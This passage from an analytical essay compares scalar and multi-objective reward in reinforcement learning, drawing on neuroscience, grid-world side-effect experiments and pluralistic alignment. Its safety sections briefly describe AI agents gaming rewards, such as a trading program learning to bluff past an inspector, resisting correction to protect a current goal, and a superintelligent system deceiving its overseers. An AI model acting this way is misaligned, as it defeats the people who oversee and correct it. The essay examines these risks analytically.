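The reply is more convincing on generalisation. Its example is a self-driving car whose designers have combined travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use into one carefully tuned reward. If fuel becomes much more expensive, they must redefine the reward and the car must learn again. A car with a vector reward can use multi-policy learning to learn in advance which policies are best for different weightings of the objectives. It follows the policy that suits the current weights while learning about the others from the same experience.

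Suppose a fast policy takes 30 minutes and 4 litres of fuel per trip, a slow one takes 40 minutes and 3 litres, and each minute costs the passenger €0.20. At €1.50 a litre, the fast trip costs €12.00 and the slow one €12.50. At €3 a litre, the fast trip costs €18 and the slow one €17, so the slow policy is better. A car that has stored minutes and litres separately can calculate the new costs without any more driving, but one that has stored only the €12 total can't, because it has no record of how much of that was fuel.

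Vamplew and colleagues say that a scalar agent has "no basis for adapting its behaviour" if its reward changes significantly, because it has observed only its current reward. This argument overlooks the agent's other observations. In Silver and colleagues' account, an effective agent may use "additional experiential signals", for instance by learning to predict its observations and planning with those predictions. A car trained with a scalar reward can learn from its fuel gauge how much fuel each route uses. If it also observes the price of fuel, and prices varied during training, it can learn to drive differently when fuel is expensive.

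The car with a scalar reward is at a disadvantage when its designers change the reward and nothing it observes reveals the change, because it must work out the new priorities from the rewards themselves. But Silver and colleagues were discussing a different kind of generalisation, in which an animal with an unchanged goal encounters a new tree, an injury or a drought. The car example shows that vector rewards help an agent adapt quickly to new goals. It doesn't show whether an agent with a scalar reward can adapt to new circumstances when its goal stays the same.

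### One reward for a whole body

Vamplew and colleagues reason that if vector rewards are the better model, animals should show signs of them. Natural selection favours one thing, reproductive success, but animals don't pursue that directly. They have hunger, thirst, sexual desire and social attachments. Even a need for salt involves taste receptors, signals from swallowing and digestion, and detectors of the blood's concentration. Because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single reward signal could combine them.

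Dopamine, a chemical messenger, may provide the brain with a single reward signal. Many neurons that release it signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Vamplew and colleagues answer that one signal can still serve several objectives. They also grant that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may represent value in a "common currency", but food is worth more to a hungry animal and water more to a thirsty one. In their view, these changes in relative value limit any account based on a single objective.

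A scalar reward can have shifting exchange rates too, if it depends on the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, described the body as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose and temperature, each with an ideal value h*. They defined the animal's drive as its distance from the ideal,

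D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

and the reward as the reduction in drive, rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. Take n = 4 and m = 2, and an animal that is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food. One unit of water cuts the drive from √82 to √17, a reward of about 4.9. One unit of food cuts it from √82 to √81, a reward of about 0.06. If the shortages were the other way round, so would the rewards be.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising this reward keeps the body stable as long as the animal discounts the future. In discrete steps, the discounted sum of rewards works out as

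D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change its starting drive, D₀, so the policy with the highest return also has the lowest discounted drive. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an animal could starve for weeks without lowering its total reward if it recovered by the end.

This defeats the argument from exchange rates, and probably the one from time scales, since an injury can raise the drive at once and a missed meal can raise it slowly. This requires the agent to observe the state of its body. A defender of the reply could still point out that the drive is a single number computed from separate needs. The remaining question is whether keeping those needs separate during learning helps.

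### Separate drives against a combined reward

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested this in a simulated grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. An agent had four internal levels, which started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. The ideal value for each was 5, and the agent had a single lifetime of 30,000 steps to learn to keep all four near it.

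One type of agent learned from Keramati and Gutkin's combined reward. The other had four modules, each rewarded for only one level. Each module estimated how good every move would be for its own level. The agent added up these estimates and usually took the move with the highest total. Both types had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and the researchers chose the discount factor that suited the combined agent best.

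Learning agents usually begin by moving at random to explore their world. The combined agent did better with longer random periods, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or outperformed the best combined agents with almost no random period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module pursues its own goal, it exposes the others to situations they would not have reached on their own. Halfway through another test, they fixed one of the four levels at 20. The combined agent lost control of the other three and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

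Part of that last difference may come from the formula. When one level is stuck 15 units from its ideal, correcting a one-unit shortage in a second level reduces the combined drive from √(15⁴ + 1) to 15², which gives a reward of about 0.002. The module responsible for the second level gets a reward of 1 for the same correction. Adding the four modules' rewards would give a scalar reward without this weakness, but the comparison did not include an agent trained on that sum.

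A longer study by the same four researchers, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found similar advantages in various simulated environments, and modular agents still coped as the number of needs grew. These results are good reasons to build agents with separate drives, but they don't show that a single reward is insufficient for the task. In the 2022 experiments, the combined agent also learned to keep its levels near the ideal when nothing interfered.

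### What dopamine carries

Animals sometimes adapt faster than a simple learner with one stored value could. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, discuss an experiment in which rats learned that one lever meant sweet juice and another meant extremely unpleasant salt water. When researchers put the rats into a state resembling salt deprivation, which they had never experienced, the rats went straight to the salt lever. A learner that had stored only "this lever is bad" would have needed to taste the salt water again before choosing that lever.

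In Millidge and colleagues' model, the animal learns a separate value Vᵢ for each type of reward and weights it by current need mᵢ, giving a total value of Σ mᵢVᵢ. This has the same structure as the car example. A rat with a single reward could also solve the problem by planning, if it remembered which lever gave salt and knew that it now needed salt. Millidge and colleagues doubt that explanation because planning is thought to depend on the cortex, and fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs.

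Their model predicts that individual dopamine neurons should respond more to some types of reward than to others. They checked this against earlier recordings of 19 neurons in one monkey that had learned to associate pictures with juice or banana. All 19 responded to how much the monkey valued the reward, but in 7 the response also depended on the type of reward. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture and did not divide cleanly into food neurons and drink neurons. The evidence favours several reward signals over one, but it comes from a single animal.

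Other recent experiments have found dopamine signals that don't concern reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine tracked how unexpected a movement was. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task and grew when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual sound, but it didn't respond to unexpectedly large or small rewards. Triggering dopamine release there made mice more likely to repeat the action they had just taken. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in rats also reflected errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animals.

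The classic theory still has experimental support. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, say its central finding is probably among the most replicated in neuroscience, although only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in the original monkey experiments fitted it. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that one dopamine circuit is wired to perform the standard prediction-error calculation.

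So the brain has several teaching signals, but not all of them are rewards. An error in predicting a movement or a neutral cue helps an animal learn without making any outcome more desirable. Such errors resemble the additional signals that Silver and colleagues allow. Of these findings, only the juice and banana recordings are directly relevant to whether animals have a vector reward.

### Rewards that an agent builds for itself

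The biological evidence also supports Silver and colleagues' argument in one respect. If natural selection has a single objective and has produced animals with many drives, then pursuing one objective can lead to an intelligence that handles several. Silver and colleagues write that selection for reproductive success may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that learning from an internal reward may explain how it becomes an adult brain. They add in a footnote that the internal reward may differ from the goal it serves.

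Vamplew and colleagues accept that a program with one external reward might also construct internal rewards, and that these could help it learn. In their example, a team of robotic rovers looking for life on another planet would learn very little from a single reward at the end of the mission, and much more from smaller rewards for activities that tend to lead to a discovery. But they think that a program would have to modify its own internal structure to become multi-objective this way, and that designers would find it easier to supply several rewards from the start.

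They then concede that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is theoretical, so such practical considerations "do not constitute an argument against the hypothesis". This concession applies beyond the passage on internal rewards, because faster learning and quicker adaptation, the main advantages claimed for vectors in perception and generalisation, are practical too. They are reasons to design agents differently, but they don't rule out that a scalar reward would eventually produce the same abilities.

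### Reasoning models

Developers also train language models to reason by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems. A prominent example from early 2025 was R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its reward depended on the answer and its format, not on the intermediate steps. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and often checked and revised its work. As with AlphaZero, a simple scalar reward improved several skills that nobody had rewarded separately.

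It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than AlphaZero, though, because these models have already learned to predict enormous amounts of human text, including worked solutions. The reward builds on the abilities they gained that way. Silver and colleagues do allow an artificial agent to begin with knowledge supplied by its designers, so one could compare this earlier training to evolution. But the models acquired their language by predicting text, not by maximising reward, and it is hard to say how much of their intelligence comes from the reward. Hayes and colleagues found in *Beyond the Best Guess* that reinforcement learning improved models' first guesses but made the models narrower overall, which suggests that part of the gain comes from using existing abilities more reliably.

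Like Go, these tasks avoid the conflicts the reply is about. Many other tasks have no checker to mark answers right or wrong. For open-ended work such as creative writing, the survey *Toward large reasoning models* describes agents that record what they observed and which actions succeeded or failed, draw lessons from the record in words, and apply them in later attempts. Such agents learn from much more than one number, as Silver and colleagues expected effective agents to do, but we can't tell from this whether their goals could be reduced to a single number.

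## Is an agent that maximises one number more dangerous?

Near the end of "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or even set up a pebble-collecting company. They present this as evidence that general intelligence can come from an innocuous reward. The passage reminded Vamplew and colleagues of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources.

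The comparison is fair, because the pebble agent's reward gives it no reason to stop when collecting begins to harm people. Silver and colleagues don't discuss safety or suggest a reward for a real general agent. But they aren't proposing to build a pebble collector, and they allow for rewards from people, such as a thumbs-up or answers to a questionnaire. The pebble example shows that a crude reward can be dangerous, but not that using a single number is. To support that second claim, Vamplew and colleagues argue that a scalar agent ignores whatever its reward leaves out, that one number is harder to specify correctly, that people disagree and change their minds, and that a scalar agent can't explain its trade-offs.

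### Whatever the reward leaves out

Suppose the designers add a second reward of −1 for every injury to a person. If the agent adds the two rewards and gives injuries a weight of 1,000, it will accept an injury whenever that brings in more than 1,000 extra pebbles, and a larger weight only raises that number. An agent with a threshold first keeps expected injuries below a fixed limit and only then counts pebbles, so it won't go over the limit for any number of pebbles. Multi-objective methods allow this kind of non-linear utility function, which here is clearly safer than a weighted sum.

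But the threshold protects only what the designers have listed. If they didn't think of the birds that nest on the beach, the agent will strip the beach, because every pebble raises its utility. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes the general point that designers must also specify how a system should behave outside its task, which is "hard to fully cover". A longer list of rewards covers more, but it can still omit things, as a scalar reward can.

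Having several rewards doesn't limit maximisation either, since an agent with ten rewards and an uncapped utility function has no reason to stop. Vamplew and colleagues mention another remedy that safety researchers have proposed, satisficing, which means aiming for a good enough result instead of the largest possible one. This can work with a single reward. An agent rewarded only for pebbles, whose utility stops rising at 100, has little reason to collect more. It might still go to great lengths to make sure it really has 100, so the cap isn't complete protection.

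The reply also gives a more ordinary example, in which programs store and trade locally generated green energy for homeowners. Each program's main goal is to keep the home comfortable and the bills low. A program might do this better by submitting bluff bids or manipulating the market, which Vamplew and colleagues consider unacceptable even if the reward favours it. A separate reward for honest bidding would help if someone could measure honesty. If the measure counts only the bluffs that an inspector catches, the program can learn to bluff more subtly, whether the penalty is separate or part of a total.

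### What separate channels add

Vamplew and colleagues summarised their case in a forum post. One commenter agreed that designers should build information about human values into an AI, but didn't see why multi-objective methods were especially interesting. He or she asked for an example of something that wasn't an obvious consequence of splitting the reward into several channels.

Vamplew answered that reinforcement learning might not be the best route to AGI, but that DeepMind and others would probably try it. If they used a scalar reward, he expected three problems:

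- Designers would find it very difficult to write one reward that accounts for every factor, so mistakes would be more likely.
- The agent would find it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn the best trade-off among those factors.
- The agent couldn't learn about rewards other than its current one, so it would adapt poorly when people's values changed.

The familiar problems with trade-offs (weighted sums) and changing values (more expensive fuel) are not specifically about safety. The difficulty of writing the reward is a safety problem, because an error in the reward can make harmful behaviour optimal.

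Designers who keep the rewards separate still have to decide how much each should count, because they have to write a utility function. But they can describe each objective in its own terms, which Vamplew and colleagues find more intuitive. Vamplew and colleagues also suggest using several independently specified rewards to reduce the risk of error. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, suggest this might work because the agent has less incentive to exploit the flaws in any one measure if the measures are only loosely related and none can dominate. They did not test this idea. Smith is also one of the reply's twelve authors.

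### An experiment on side effects

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence on how hard it is to write rewards, using simple grid worlds they designed. The agent has to complete a task without doing unnecessary damage. It receives one reward for the task and a separate safety reward for leaving its surroundings as they were. The safety reward tracks changes, so an agent that puts something back recovers the reward it lost by moving it. A performance score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers really want.

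Smith and colleagues reran the experiment with new types of agent. Each agent had 5,000 practice episodes and then 100 test episodes, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

In one world, named after the puzzle game Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or push it to the left. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1. The hidden score also deducts 25 points for each wall that the box touches at the end, which makes 50 for a corner. Pushing the box into the corner takes 4 steps and scores 50 − 4 − 50 = −4, while pushing it left takes 10 steps and scores 50 − 10 = 40.

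The table compares two of the agents after training. One pursues the task only once it expects to meet a safety threshold. The other maximises the plain sum of the two rewards. The last column shows the plain-sum agent's results when the researchers multiplied the safety reward by 100.

| World | Threshold | Plain sum | Plain sum, safety × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 36.0 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
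| Doors | 43.0 | 25.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | 40.0 | −4.0 | 40.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.6 | 43.7 | 43.6 |

With the original rewards, the plain-sum agent put the box in the corner, because the quick route scored six points more on the task and the safety reward was too small to make up the difference. Multiplying the safety reward by 10 was not enough, but with a multiplier of 100 the agent behaved as safely as the one with the threshold, while still maximising one number.

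But the designers would have had to find that setting, and outside an experiment they have no hidden score to guide them. In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues recall that for some problems in the 2021 work, single-objective agents took much more time and effort to tune. The rerun partly supports them. When Smith and colleagues varied the task reward from a hundredth to a hundred times its original size, the threshold agent's results hardly changed, while the plain-sum agent's often did. But the threshold agent's designers had tuned it to the original safety reward, and when the researchers cut that reward to a hundredth, the threshold agent put the box in the corner too.

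Thresholds can also interfere with learning. In the bottle worlds, the agent delivers bottles and sometimes drops one on the way. Early in training, the threshold agent's random moves could make finishing the job look too risky, so it stopped making progress. Smith and colleagues instead proposed a smooth utility function, which counts a gain of x as ln(x + 1) and a loss of x as 1 − eˣ. A gain of 2 is worth about 1.1, and a loss of 2 about −6.4. In the world with breakable bottles, an agent with this function averaged 6.5 during learning, and the threshold agent averaged 1.8. But the agent with the smooth function averaged only 4.4 in Sokoban after training, so it wasn't reliably safe there.

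A safety reward can also cause harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that existing penalties for side effects could give an agent a reason to prevent all irreversible changes, including those made by others. A kitchen robot with such a penalty might stop its owner from cracking an egg. Vamplew and Foale point out that broken sensors are another risk for agents that need rewards after deployment.

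### Review and adjust

Even a designer who could write any reward perfectly would have to decide whose values to put in it. Vamplew and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about basic questions in ethics and that moral priorities differ between political parties and cultures. The engineers who build a self-driving car are usually not ethicists or lawyers, and may not be responsible for how others use it. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that nobody will get the rewards right on the first try, and propose a cycle of review and adjustment taken from the "Practical guide" that Hayes helped to lead.

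The agent first learns many policies, each best for a different way of valuing the objectives. An overseer selects one, perhaps with feedback from users, and the agent carries it out. The overseer then reviews the outcome and the agent's explanation, either after an incident or during a regular inspection. If the agent struck the wrong balance, the overseer can switch to another policy without retraining the agent. If an objective was missing, the designers can add it, though the agent must then learn about it.

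Adding objectives is the reply's best answer to the problem of omissions, because it assumes that the first list will be incomplete. But it works only if people notice the harm while they can still act, and a paperclip maximiser might not leave them time.

An agent sometimes has to act before a person can review its decision. In the reply's example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognises it as an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, product damage and production. The system should try to reach a responsible person and, if it can't, shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there may be no time for either, so the system has to act and report what it did for later review.

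This is sensible behaviour, but it requires more than separate rewards. The system must also detect its uncertainty about which trade-off people want, and Vamplew and colleagues rely on additional probabilistic methods for that. A scalar agent that was uncertain about its reward could also ask for help. Separate rewards do make it easier to specify what the uncertainty is about, provided that animal safety is one of them. If it isn't, the system may detect no conflict and carry on.

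In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) built a small working version of the cycle. Their agent had a main task and two further objectives for avoiding different kinds of impact, which could conflict with each other. It learned a set of policies before deployment, without knowing what its user cared about. After each action, it checked whether the user was upset and whether something it had just done could be the cause. If so, it apologised, explained what it had done wrong and raised the threshold for the relevant objective, which switched it to a different policy. In some scenarios, it then avoided the unwanted impact completely. The user was a simple simulation, so the study did not solve the harder problem of reading a real person's reactions.

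In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton described a similar way to correct scalar rewards. They suggested that a neural network could combine measurements such as heart rate and hours of sleep into one reward suited to the user's goal, and that the user's feedback could change how it combined them. In the paperclip problem, the reward could change in response to people's concern before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledged that this wouldn't guarantee perfect alignment.

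Both proposals expect mistakes and rely on people to correct them. An agent that has already learned many policies can respond faster when people want a different balance between objectives, whereas a scalar agent usually needs more training. But either agent might have a reason to resist correction if it cares only about its present goal, because a new goal would make it worse at achieving that one.

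Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent AGI might want to deceive its overseers and be very good at it, or might simply be too complex for people to understand. They still think oversight is worth attempting, and that having several objectives would make an AGI more transparent. But they concede that their approach "will not necessarily guarantee a manageable superhuman AGI". Their cycle also allows the overseer to be another AGI, or even the same one, so the review might involve no human judgement.

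### Can the agent explain itself?

An overseer needs a good explanation to review an agent's decision, and separate rewards let the agent name the trade-off it made. In the forum post, Vamplew and colleagues imagine a robot explaining that it went left because this took only a few seconds longer and halved the risk of hitting someone. An overseer could object, for instance, that the robot should have accepted an even longer detour.

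This is an advantage, but an agent can have it without separate rewards during training. The designer of a scalar reward often measures time and collision risk before adding them up, and could train a second model to predict each of them for the agent's possible actions. The robot could then give the same explanation while still maximising one number. Its predictions might also be wrong, and neither design would reveal effects that nobody had thought to measure.

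### Many people and many rewards

A single overseer can't represent everyone whom an AI system affects. Hayes took up this problem as third author of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), a short paper on pluralistic alignment, which means making AI serve people with different values. The paper distinguishes three aims for an agent: to weigh several values, to let users change the balance, and to take account of differences among the people it affects.

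For the last of these, they suggest giving each person a separate entry in the reward vector and combining the entries with a utility function that favours fairness. One option, the generalised Gini function, sorts the people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With three people and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that gives them utilities of 1, 5 and 9 scores 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.8 = 3.8. One that gives them 4, 4 and 5 scores 2 + 1.2 + 1 = 4.2, so the agent prefers it despite its lower total. The agent still maximises one number, and somebody has to choose the weights. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a utility function fixed in advance may only represent average preferences and neglect minorities, while voting on policies would be slow and have other problems.

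They also describe several ways of training language models with more than one reward. One group trained separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, then combined their scores in a weighted sum. Another balanced 19 objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety, with weights that depended on the context. A third trained a separate copy of the model for each objective and blended the copies' parameters when someone used the system, so users could change the balance without further training.

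These methods show that developers can keep rewards separate for at least part of the process, but they are hard to scale up. Most multi-objective research considers only two to four objectives. One psychological theory lists ten basic human values, and a system with a separate objective for each affected person could need far more. Vamplew and colleagues also report a shortage of suitable feedback data. Even the most diverse dataset they discuss was entirely in English and came from online workers.

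Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* how much can depend on the way a second reward is added to training. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to search Wikipedia and answer questions that often required several facts. The basic reward measured how closely the final answer matched the correct one, and a second reward was given for finding the evidence needed. In one version, they added the second reward to the answer score, so the whole attempt received a single total. In another, they left the answer score unchanged and gave the extra credit only to the search that had found the evidence.

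On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the model averaged 51.25 with the answer reward alone, 52.64 with the combined total and 54.34 with separate credit. The total measured how well an attempt had gone but didn't identify which search had helped. When the researchers gave credit for a fact only after the model had found the facts it depended on, the difference almost disappeared, with scores of 52.82 for the total and 52.96 for separate credit. Separate credit therefore helped the model learn to search, but how much it helped depended on what the extra reward measured. The experiment didn't test whether separate credit made the model safer.
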